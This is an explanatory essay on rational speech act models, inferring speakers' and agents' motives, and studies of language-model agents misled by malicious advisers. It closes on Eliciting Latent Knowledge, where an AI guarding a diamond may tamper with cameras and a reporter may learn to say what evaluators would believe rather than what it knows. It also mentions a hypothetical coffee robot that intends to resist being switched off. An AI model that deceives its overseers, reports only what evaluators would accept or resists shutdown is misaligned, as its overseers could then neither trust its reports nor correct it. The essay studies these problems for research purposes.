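The literal listener rules out only the worlds in which the words are false. The speaker knows the true world and prefers words that would lead a literal listener to it. The parameter α sets how strong this preference is. In some versions, the speaker also tends to avoid long or difficult words. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer which world probably led to the speaker's choice of words.

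For the exam, suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which everybody passed and one in which only some did. The speaker can say "some" or "all", neither word has a cost, and α is 1.

1. "Some" is true in both worlds, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. "All" is true only if everybody passed, so it gives that world a probability of 1.
2. If not everybody passed, the speaker can only say "some". If everybody passed, "some" has weight 0.5 and "all" has weight 1, so the speaker says "some" a third of the time.
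3. The pragmatic listener compares 1 with 1/3. The probability that not everybody passed is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

The literal meaning of "some" leaves each of the two worlds at a probability of 0.5, and the shift away from 0.5 comes from the word the speaker did not use. The inference is stronger when the speaker cares more about being informative, and with α at 4 the probability is 0.94.

### When the speaker may have a motive

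Now suppose there is an even chance that the speaker wants to play down the result and says "some" whatever the facts. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, show how such a speaker fits into the model. They add a second term to the speaker's utility, for a belief w* that the speaker wants the listener to hold:

U(u; w, w*) = ln L0(w | u) + β · ln L0(w* | u)

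The first term rewards words that lead the listener to the truth, the second rewards words that lead the listener to w*, and β is the strength of the persuasive goal. If w* is "not everybody passed", then "all" would leave a literal listener certain that w* is false. The second term for "all" is then minus infinity for any β above zero, so this speaker always says "some".

The listener now has four cases to consider, each with a prior probability of 0.25.

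| Who passed | Speaker's goal | Chance of saying "some" | Product | Share after hearing "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not everybody | inform | 1 | 0.250 | 0.30 |
| everybody | inform | 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.10 |
| not everybody | play down | 1 | 0.250 | 0.30 |
| everybody | play down | 1 | 0.250 | 0.30 |

The probability that not everybody passed is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, down from 0.75. The probability that the speaker is playing down the result has risen from 0.50 to 0.60.

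A third quantity in the table moves the other way. The probability that a speaker who says "some" wants the listener to conclude that not everybody passed is 0.90, up from 0.75 in the original model. The 0.90 includes both speakers who are playing down the result and informers who know that some failed. In Grice's terms, a speaker who is playing down the result hides his motive but not his message. Allowing for a motive makes the listener more certain of what the speaker means but less certain that it is true.

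As in the bridge example, learning the truth changes the listener's opinion of the speaker. If the listener learns that everybody passed, the probability that the speaker was playing down the result rises to 0.75. A listener who already knew that 90% of classes pass in full would have suspected this on hearing "some", giving a probability of 0.66 that the speaker was playing down the result and only 0.13 that anybody failed. A speaker who has seen only a few of the results would also say "some" whether or not everybody passed. Replacing the motivated speaker with this ignorant one leaves every number in the table unchanged, so the listener cannot tell from a single remark which of the two is speaking.

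The literal words are true in all four cases. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example, in which an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In the paper's simulations, listeners who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but persuaders easily misled them. Listeners who allowed for bias took longer but recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade. Selective truths may also persuade real audiences as well as lies do. *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a randomised experiment and found that falsehoods were no more persuasive.

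### Weak evidence from a persuader

The direction of a motive matters as much as its presence. If the teacher never lies but might instead want to boast, "some" is stronger evidence that not everybody passed than it would be from a neutral speaker, because a boastful teacher would have said "all" if it were true. With a 50% chance that the teacher wants to boast, the probability that not everybody passed rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

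Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins tested this prediction with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant wins if the judge decides "longer", and the other wins if the judge decides "shorter". The judge knows these rules.

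Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If he picked it at random, it is weak evidence in his favour. But if he always shows the longest stick, the other four must all be shorter than 6 inches. If lengths are spread evenly, those four average about 3.5 inches, and all five average about 4. Under these assumptions, showing any stick shorter than about 7.7 inches counts against him.

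Of the 804 people recruited, 723 completed the task and passed the attention checks. They first said which stick from an example set each contestant would show. Then, acting as judge, they gave ratings on a slider where 50 meant undecided. About two thirds (485) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw weak evidence, their average rating was 34.7, so the evidence had backfired. The other 238, who had expected contestants to hold back their strongest stick, gave an average rating of 50.1. The effect of the same stick therefore depended on how people thought it had been chosen.

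The statistical comparison with rival models is less decisive. The best RSA model used each person's earlier expectation to predict how suspicious they would be as a judge. It scored −16.4 on a measure of fit where lower is better, against −13.3 for the best rival without social reasoning, but the standard errors of these scores are about 9. The RSA model that treated everybody alike also scored −13.3. The difference between the two groups of people is stronger evidence, but it is a correlation. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that those who expected weaker sticks might differ in attention or motivation.

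Contestants in this game cannot lie, because they can only show sticks that exist. Oey, Schachner and Vul have studied outright lies with related models, in which the speaker is purely an adversary. Most advisers are somewhere between adversarial and purely helpful, so a general model has to cover that range.

### How people discount advice

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, built such a model. Their speaker chooses advice according to a mixture of the listener's reward R_L and his own reward R_S from the listener's action a:

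R(a) = λ · R_L(a) + (1 − λ) · R_S(a)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (pure selfishness) to 1 (pure altruism). The listener infers the probable value of R_L from the advice. A large commission is enough to explain a selfish speaker's advice, just as the sales motive was enough to explain the remark about the bridge, but it should matter less when the speaker cares about the listener.

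In the first experiment, 626 adults in the United States judged recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. For the credit card, the recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants rated the card for each of the 16 combinations, and later rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was. The model predicted the card ratings from these later ratings.

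People trusted advice less as the bonus grew, and more when the adviser was close to them. Closeness also reduced the effect of the bonus. The model's average predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.96 for the card, 0.94 for the house and 0.99 for the prescription. The mean correlation for individual participants was lower, at 0.60. A much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's incentive from his benevolence, fitted the overall ratings slightly better, but the full model better predicted how closeness changed the effect of the bonus.

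The second experiment separated the two explanations more clearly by linking the rewards, so that the adviser and the listener split the referral bonus for the card. Larger bonuses should then make the advice more attractive, and for the 555 participants they did. The full model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios. The subtraction rule predicted the opposite, and its correlations ranged from −0.21 to −0.59. Oktar and colleagues concede that a rule that added the incentive would have worked here, but no single rule of this type fits both experiments. Their result applies to people who understood that the rewards were linked, because they excluded 83 who did not.

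People do not reason this well about every kind of source. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) had learners guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues, and found limitations in how they handled random or deliberately misleading clues.

### Language models on vignettes

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the same advice problems. It began with a simpler test that Watson and Morgan had designed for people in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*. One player counts coloured dots, and a second player then sees either the first player's advice or, by spying, their actual answer. People moved slightly less towards advice (0.34 of the way) than towards a spied answer (0.37). GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave advice less weight.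 But reasoning step by step before answering made the models more open to both kinds of influence, and they usually moved more than 0.6 of the way.

On the vignettes about cards, houses and prescriptions, Wu and colleagues asked each model how far it trusted each speaker, how attractive each incentive was and how good the recommended option was. They then checked whether the third answer followed from the first two, as it should under the Bayesian model. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models without extended reasoning. The reasoning models did worse, with correlations of about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. For DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was 0.79 when it received the advice itself and −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it.

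These scores measure whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other, so a model that trusted strangers too much would still score well if it allowed for that trust correctly. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) gives some reason to worry about models' starting assumptions. It compared people's ratings of four motives with those of simulated respondents produced by Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and its title gives the direction of the bias. Simulating a respondent is a different task from judging a speaker. If the bias carries over, though, a model might put the chance that a speaker is playing down the exam result at 10% instead of 50%, for example. It would then believe the implied message with probability 0.71 instead of 0.60.

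### Language models on material from the web

Wu and colleagues then replaced the vignettes with transcripts of 300 randomly chosen YouTube sponsorship segments and removed the product names. Across three models and four ways of asking, the correlation with the Bayesian model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in every case, but to at most 0.31. Shorter transcripts generally gave better results, which suggests that irrelevant detail distracts the models.

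Some of the drop in scores probably comes from differences between the vignettes and the YouTube transcripts. In the vignettes, a model compared bonuses of $0 and $1,000 within one conversation. On YouTube, every speaker was paid to promote a product, and the model saw each transcript separately. Smaller differences between speakers tend to weaken a correlation. Nobody measured how good the advertised products were, so we can't tell from the low scores how often the models were misled.

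*Under the Influence* measures that more directly, with models from 2026 and tasks that have a correct answer. An agent had to find a safe download among websites that included real scams and viruses, choose the best offer among online listings that included a scam, or accept the one code change that fixed a security flaw. The websites and listings came from the web, but a language model wrote the code. GPT-5 knew the best choice and sent the agent suggestions at every step, under hidden instructions either to help or to mislead it.

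Without advice, the six agents solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised the average by 20 percentage points, to 91%. Malicious advice lowered it by 41 points, with drops of 50 points on the websites, 46 on the listings and 26 on the code. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the websites and only 10 on the code. The figures for single models are rough because there were four website tasks and ten of each other kind, but the average drop is too large to be due to chance.

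The agents could often tell that the advice was bad. When asked to rate a suggested action from −1 to 1 before taking it, every model rated malicious suggestions negatively on average and helpful ones positively. The agents seem to fail in how they use these ratings. The researchers therefore wrote a program that takes the agent's ratings, uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of the adviser, and decides whether to follow the advice. They report that, when the adviser is malicious, the program helps agents return to the performance they had without advice, and that it keeps most of the benefit of good advice.

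A test of vigilance needs both kinds of adviser, since an agent that ignored everybody would be immune to malicious advice. *Correction or Manipulation?* builds this into its design. A user pushes an agent to change its answer, in some cases when the agent is right and in others when it is wrong, and the study applies signal detection theory to the agent's concessions. The standard measure is

d′ = z(rate of conceding when the user is right) − z(rate of conceding when the user is wrong)

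where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. An agent with made-up rates of 80% and 50% has a d′ of 0.84, and so does an agent with rates of 50% and 20%. The first gives way far more often, but the two are equally good at telling correction from manipulation.

### Who decides what the speaker could have said?

The probabilities in the exam example depend on a list of words and goals that somebody chose in advance. Suppose the speaker could also have said "some but not all", which is true in only one world. A speaker who knows that only some passed would then say plain "some" a third of the time, as often as a speaker who knows that everybody passed, so the listener could no longer infer from "some" that anybody failed. Linguists call this the symmetry problem.

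| What the modeller allows | Probability that not everybody passed, given "some" |
|---|---|
| "some" and "all", from a speaker who informs | 0.75 |
| also "some but not all", at no cost | 0.50 |
| also "some but not all", at a cost that cuts its weight to a quarter | 0.67 |
| "some" and "all", with an even chance of playing down | 0.60 |
| "some" and "all", with an even chance of truthful boasting | 0.86 |

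Penalizing longer phrases restores part of the inference, but the modeller chooses the penalty too. Introductory examples avoid the difficulty by limiting what the speaker can say. In *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a speaker who wants to point out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square must choose one of four single words.

The list of possible goals is also open-ended. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) describes speakers who consider what listeners will do when choosing which beliefs to encourage. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) gives the example of a baker who asks how a cake tasted. The person answering may want to be accurate or to make the baker feel good. A listener who doesn't consider kindness as a possible goal will take polite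 praise as evidence that the cake tasted good. With enough freedom to add words and goals, a modeller could fit almost any judgement after the fact.

The best reply is that researchers can fix or measure these ingredients before looking at the judgements they want to explain. In the Stick Contest, the alternatives are five sticks, everybody knows the possible lengths, and before acting as judges, participants said what they expected contestants to do. Oktar and colleagues measured trust and incentives separately, then changed the reward structure, which reversed the predicted effect of a bonus. A model that only described people's ratings after the fact would not have predicted the reversal.

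This answers the charge that the theory is empty, but it helps less with an ordinary remark, where the listener isn't given a list of alternative statements. The vigilant listeners in Fang and colleagues' work resist selective truths because they consider what else the speaker could have said. A patient who doesn't know that the investigator could have reported the overall improvement rate will not notice that it is missing. A persuader can also anticipate suspicion. Barnett and colleagues point out that when listeners are unsure of his agenda, he may hold back his strongest evidence to look neutral.

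Hearing more from the same speaker helps with some of this. Suppose the teacher reports on ten classes and says "some" each time. An informer would do that with probability (2/3)^10, or about 0.02, so the probability that the teacher is playing down the results rises from 0.60 to 0.98. But a teacher who never sees more than a few of the papers would also say "some" ten times. To tell whether the teacher is playing down the results or hasn't seen them all, the listener would have to look at what he does, such as whether he opens the full list of results before he speaks.

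## Inferring an agent's goals from its words and actions

An agent usually loses more by acting against its own beliefs than by saying something misleading. A salesman loses nothing by calling an unsafe bridge safe, but he will probably avoid crossing it himself. An agent plans by working out which action best serves its goal, given what it believes. An observer can reverse this with Bayes' rule, inferring the agent's likely goals and beliefs from its actions, which cognitive scientists call inverse planning.

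### Working back from a choice

The observer first needs a rule for how agents choose. The usual one makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | g, b) = exp(β · V(a; g, b)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · V(a′; g, b))

Here V(a; g, b) is how well action a serves goal g if belief b is correct, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always chooses the best action. The speaker in the rational speech act model chooses words by the same kind of rule.

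Suppose a driver values crossing a bridge at 1 and taking a detour at 0 if he believes the bridge is safe, and the reverse if he believes it is unsafe. With β = 2, he chooses the option he values more with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

A speaker's route home depends on whether he believes a bridge is safe, but not on whether he is selling it. What he says about the bridge depends on both. Suppose 60% of speakers believe the bridge is safe and, independently, 30% are selling it. Those who aren't selling are informers, who call it safe with probability 0.95 if they believe it is and 0.05 if they don't. Sellers call it safe with probability 0.98 whatever they believe. One speaker says the bridge is safe and drives home by the detour.

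| He believes the bridge is | Goal | Prior | Says "safe" | Takes the detour | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | inform | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| safe | sell | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.021 |
| unsafe | inform | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.012 |
| unsafe | sell | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.104 |

The probability that he is selling is 0.68, and the probability that he believes the bridge is unsafe is 0.63. The detour alone would have left the probability of selling at 0.30, because informers and sellers choose their routes the same way. His statement that the bridge is safe would alone have raised it to 0.42. Together they are much stronger evidence, because sellers are the most likely to call a bridge safe and then avoid it. If he had driven across, the probability of selling would have been 0.32.

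The calculation assumes that the speaker isn't choosing his route for an audience. A salesman who knows a customer is watching may drive across a bridge he distrusts as part of his sales pitch.

### Comparing the model with people's judgements

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, tested whether people reason in this way about what others believe. Participants watched an animated player move through a maze to collect one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and some keys were in boxes. Only the player knew what was in the boxes. As the player moved, participants ticked the gems he might be after and rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" on a scale from 1 to 7.

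The model lists every combination of a goal and a set of box contents, and multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of each of the player's moves given that combination. A language model translates each sentence into a logical formula, and the probability of the sentence is the share of the total weight on combinations that make it true. In one maze, the player picks up a red key needed only for the circular gem. He still needs a blue key to reach that gem, so when he walks past box 1, both the model and the participants infer that he doesn't believe it contains a blue key.

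The 100 participants, all from the United States, each saw 9 of the 18 mazes. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A simpler model, built on the assumption that the player always moves physically closer to his goal, couldn't account for a trip to fetch a key. Its correlations were 0.17 for goals and 0.04 for beliefs.

The version that fit best gave every sentence an initial probability of one half. A strict Bayesian would start with a higher probability for "a red key in box 1 or box 2" than for "a red key in box 1". When the model included such differences, its correlation for beliefs fell to 0.86. People seem to have rated how strongly the player's moves supported a sentence, with little regard for how probable it had been beforehand.

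Because the player knows everything about the maze, his beliefs are always true. The results therefore show that people can work out what a well-informed agent knows. They give little evidence about whether people can tell an honest mistake from a lie, a distinction Ying and colleagues' model cannot represent.

### Letting a language model choose the variables

Ying and colleagues specified the possible goals and beliefs by hand, which is feasible in a maze but not in ordinary life. *AutoToM* uses a language model to do this. Given a story and a question about it, the language model identifies the events and proposes the fewest hidden variables that might be needed to answer the question. It then suggests a few values for each variable and estimates how likely each value is given the others. A program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program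 adds another hidden variable or considers an earlier event.

In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The first set of variables, which covers the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes, gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh. Adding her action and her goal raises it to 0.97, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not use roses she knew to be damaged.

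*AutoToM* answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five test sets, while GPT-4o, the language model it was built on, answered 63.4% correctly on its own. When the researchers chose the variables, the score rose only slightly, to 82.7%. The comparison covers models from 2024 and early 2025, so it doesn't show how much the method would improve a current model.

The program decides when to stop based on how certain its answer is, with a small penalty for each extra variable. It could be confident in a wrong answer if its language model makes mistaken assumptions about how people behave. This could happen with *AutoToM*'s rule that hinderers tend not to say what they believe, which catches lies but not selective truths. The drug company's investigator believes his report that some patients improved, so the rule counts the report as a sign that he wants to help.

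### Different goals behind the same behaviour

All these models assume that the agent usually does what serves its goal, but this is hard to learn from the agent's behaviour. Suppose an observer watches a driver for years and finds that he crosses the bridge on 88% of days. At least three descriptions fit this pattern.

| β | Value of crossing | Value of the detour | Crosses | Crosses if a toll lowers the value of crossing by 1 |
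|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 73% |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 88% | 98% |

The choice depends only on the product of β and the difference in value, and that product is 2 in every row. A driver with β at 1 is less reliable than one with β at 2 but cares more about crossing, and these two differences cancel out. The driver with β at −2, unlike the others, prefers the detour, but he reliably does the opposite of what he wants, so observing him on any number of ordinary days would not reveal his goal.

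The last column suggests that an intervention, charging a toll, could distinguish the three descriptions, because each predicts a different response. But the test works only if we know how much the toll changes the value of crossing for the driver. If a toll lowers that value by 2 for the driver with β at 1, he crosses 50% of the time. The driver with β at −2 also crosses 50% of the time if he enjoys paying tolls and the toll raises the value of crossing by 1. The experiment can distinguish the descriptions because we already assume that people dislike paying, and we assume roughly how much they dislike it.

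### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an agent's behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. The paper describes an agent by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy.

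The obvious reply is that a driver who hates crossing and always defeats himself is a far-fetched explanation, and that we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can generate the policy, since it takes only a short extra instruction to run the planner on the reward function. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
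2. Given the policy, short instructions also produce some absurd pairs. One describes an agent with no preferences that simply follows the policy. Another describes an agent whose only goal is to do exactly what it does. A third describes an agent that hates doing exactly what it does and always picks the worst option.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of any behaviour.

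Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the correct explanation also produces the same behaviour, and the description is only a few symbols longer. A program that picks the smallest value is about as short as one that picks the largest, so simplicity does not distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

These results hold for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short, which seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the correct explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a realistic account of human planning needs a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity leads to the absurd explanations. If it is wrong, simplicity still can't distinguish the correct explanation from its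 mirror image.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because no observation of behaviour can establish them. One example is requiring β to be positive, which rules out the self-defeating driver. The mazes and the bridge calculation both relied on this assumption.

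Looking inside the agent might supply some of the missing information. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but he has been betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he will probably win. Her action is the same even though these goals are opposites. The procedures in her head would differ, since one estimates the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But reading them requires knowing what their parts stand for, which is also a problem of interpretation.

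### What stays hidden when the agent is rational

Even if we know β and it is positive, we can't fully determine the agent's rewards from its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what unlimited observation reveals about an agent that follows the exponential rule. In a fixed environment, two kinds of change to the agent's reward function don't affect its behaviour.

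The first, potential shaping, adds a bonus for arriving in a situation and takes it back on leaving:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here, s is the situation before the action a, s′ is the situation after it, Φ is the bonus attached to each situation, and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. The bonuses along any route cancel, except for an amount fixed by the starting point, so the best route stays the best and this ambiguity is mostly harmless.

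The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Suppose a driver who crosses the bridge gets home on time on 90% of days and hits a traffic jam on the other 10%. A commuter might value getting home on time at 1.2 and the jam at −0.8. Someone who likes sitting in his car with the radio on might value them at 0.8 and 2.8. The average value of crossing is 1 for both, so with β at 2 and the detour worth 0, both cross on 88% of days. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 50%, the average falls to 0.2 for the commuter, who then crosses on 60% of days, and rises to 1.8 for the radio listener, who crosses on 97%.

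An observer who had watched only ordinary days could not have predicted either figure. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of outcomes change, behaviour observed under the old probabilities is compatible with any average value under the new ones. The result requires that rewards can depend on outcomes as well as actions, which is natural for most goals people care about.

Watching an agent in varied environments helps distinguish between goals that lead to the same behavior in one environment. A few weeks of roadworks, for example, would show whether a driver wants to get to work or to listen to the radio. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that enough environments can remove this ambiguity if the agent is known to be optimal. But watching more environments doesn't resolve their objection that an agent with both its goals and its planning reversed would behave the same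 as the original in every environment.

Asking the agent can help too. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares pairs of short sequences of events and makes more mistakes when the two are close in value. If the mistakes follow the exponential rule exactly, unlimited answers determine the reward for everything that can happen. Answers without mistakes would reveal less, because they would show which sequence is better but not by how much. Words therefore reveal more about the person's goals than actions in a single environment, provided that the person wants to answer truthfully. The radio listener, for example, may prefer to tell his employer that he hates traffic.

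### Predicting an agent in new conditions

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour in new conditions, because the observer can't see what the agent believes about those conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far past behaviour narrows down what the agent might do in new conditions. They assume that the agent uses a causal model of the world to choose the action it expects to be best, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the conditions where the observer has watched it.

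In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for three in five patients and treatment 0 for two in five. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two in five of the original patients had that blood pressure without the drug. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, so treatment 1's advantage in this group is 0.2 as a share of all the original patients.

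Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at that blood pressure. The AI might believe that treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, or the reverse, so they could raise or lower the advantage it expects from treatment 1 by up to 0.6. That advantage could therefore be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. In a made-up case where 90% of patients already have the right blood pressure, and treatment 1 works for 50 percentage points more of them than treatment 0 does, the advantage would be between 0.35 and 0.55, and the observer could rule out the AI choosing treatment 0.

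Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of limit is exact for interventions that fix a variable. Whenever the calculation fails to rule out an action, two causal models fit everything the agent has done but disagree about whether that action is best. Experience in several environments narrows the range. If the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out anything.

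The range also widens if the AI has learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. Suppose that when a patient's test results look healthy, the patient is also healthy by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time. The expected advantage of treatment 1 then lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the AI's standard to the test results, its past behaviour gives no information about what it will do.

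A capable agent plausibly has some model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a proof that an agent's policy encodes such a model if the agent can handle a wide enough range of tasks. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, and it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Testing what an action is for

An observer may also want to know which of an action's effects the agent intended. A salesman's remark can earn him a commission, please his employer and put a customer in danger, and these effects tend to occur together. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking what the agent would do if one of the effects no longer depended on its choice. An agent intended to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent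 with that outcome guaranteed.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would not want to start the fire, so he intended to collect it. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew it would happen. The definition also covers steps towards a goal. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone had already supplied them. It also intends to resist being switched off before it has fetched the coffee.

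Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of outcomes to be intended together, but only the smallest set that would make the alternative just as good if it also produced them. Requiring the smallest set excludes side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

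The test for intent has to use the agent's own beliefs about the world. Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but on the way he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted to kill his uncle, but he didn't intend to do it by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

The definition suggests an experiment in which the salesman's employer pays him the commission no matter what he says about the bridge. If he then stops calling it safe, he was probably saying so for the commission. If he continues, he may believe it, or he may have another reason that the experiment didn't remove, such as pleasing his employer. Seeing whether he crosses the bridge on his way home would help to distinguish these explanations.

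Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural version of the definition, which they use to assess the intentions of language models and reinforcement learning agents. The two versions agree if the agent keeps choosing optimally when its circumstances change, and changes its behaviour only when it benefits. That is a normative assumption, and the self-defeating driver violates it. A salesman who suspects he is being tested can also keep calling the bridge safe to hide his motive. It is therefore hard to confirm that a method has found the right goal, which is one reason researchers test such methods on language models with goals they have planted.

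## Eliciting latent knowledge and the answerer that reports its evaluator's view

Developers who want an AI system to give true answers can only reward answers they judge to be true, so the system may learn to predict their judgement instead of reporting what it knows. This problem arises even though developers seem better placed than an employer who wants honest salesmen. The employer can change what he pays them for, while training shapes the system's goals as well as its rewards.

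Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named this problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wanted a training method that would get a system to report what it knows about events its users can't see, however the system stores that knowledge.

### The guarded diamond

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and security devices too complicated for the owner to operate. It considers many plans. For each one, a predictor takes the camera footage so far and outputs the video the camera would record next. The AI then carries out the plan whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

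A plan can produce a video of a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is safe, or because somebody has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in the last two cases, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering, so it contains the information the owner needs even though the video doesn't show it. More cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that made all of them show a safe diamond.

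Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anybody can see what happened. At least two reporters would pass this training perfectly:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words.
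- The human simulator looks only at the plan and the videos, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer.

If a robber leaves a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is still there. Friedl and colleagues call the simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human. Carla's copying of Ben was a similar substitution, but a few inspections would have exposed the mistake. Nobody can check the cases where the translator and the simulator disagree.

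### Data from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues tested possible solutions with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where that method would produce the simulator. The situation only has to be possible, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. But the reporter's answer must be clearly wrong, and the predictor must clearly have the information needed to answer correctly.

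The builder first looks for cases that fool a viewer but still have correct labels. One person could operate the vault and try to fool a colleague. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the colleague checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. Because the operator supplies the correct label, training penalizes a reporter that imitates the colleague, but not one that imitates a more careful colleague who checks all 100 flaws. The second reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands.

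AI assistants could teach people that physics, but even safe and honest assistants might need far more resources to explain everything the predictor has learned than it took to train the predictor. Gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors) may discover some things with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow.

A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker replies that the best model for prediction might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video but couldn't say whether the diamond was still there.

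### Penalties for simulating

Since better data may always leave some simulator with a perfect score, the builder can also try to penalise the way a simulator works.

| Penalty on | Why it should favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. | The translator gets more complex as the predictor grows, and the simulator doesn't. |
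| computation | The translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. | Simulating human reasoning may be cheap on the training questions. |
| using late stages of the predictor's computation | The simulator needs the finished video. | What a person will believe may be settled before what will happen. |
| working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies. | The simulator can recognise one predictor and talk nonsense with all others. |
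| inconsistent answers across cases | The simulator handles each case separately. | The simulator can work out which answers will pass the consistency checks. |

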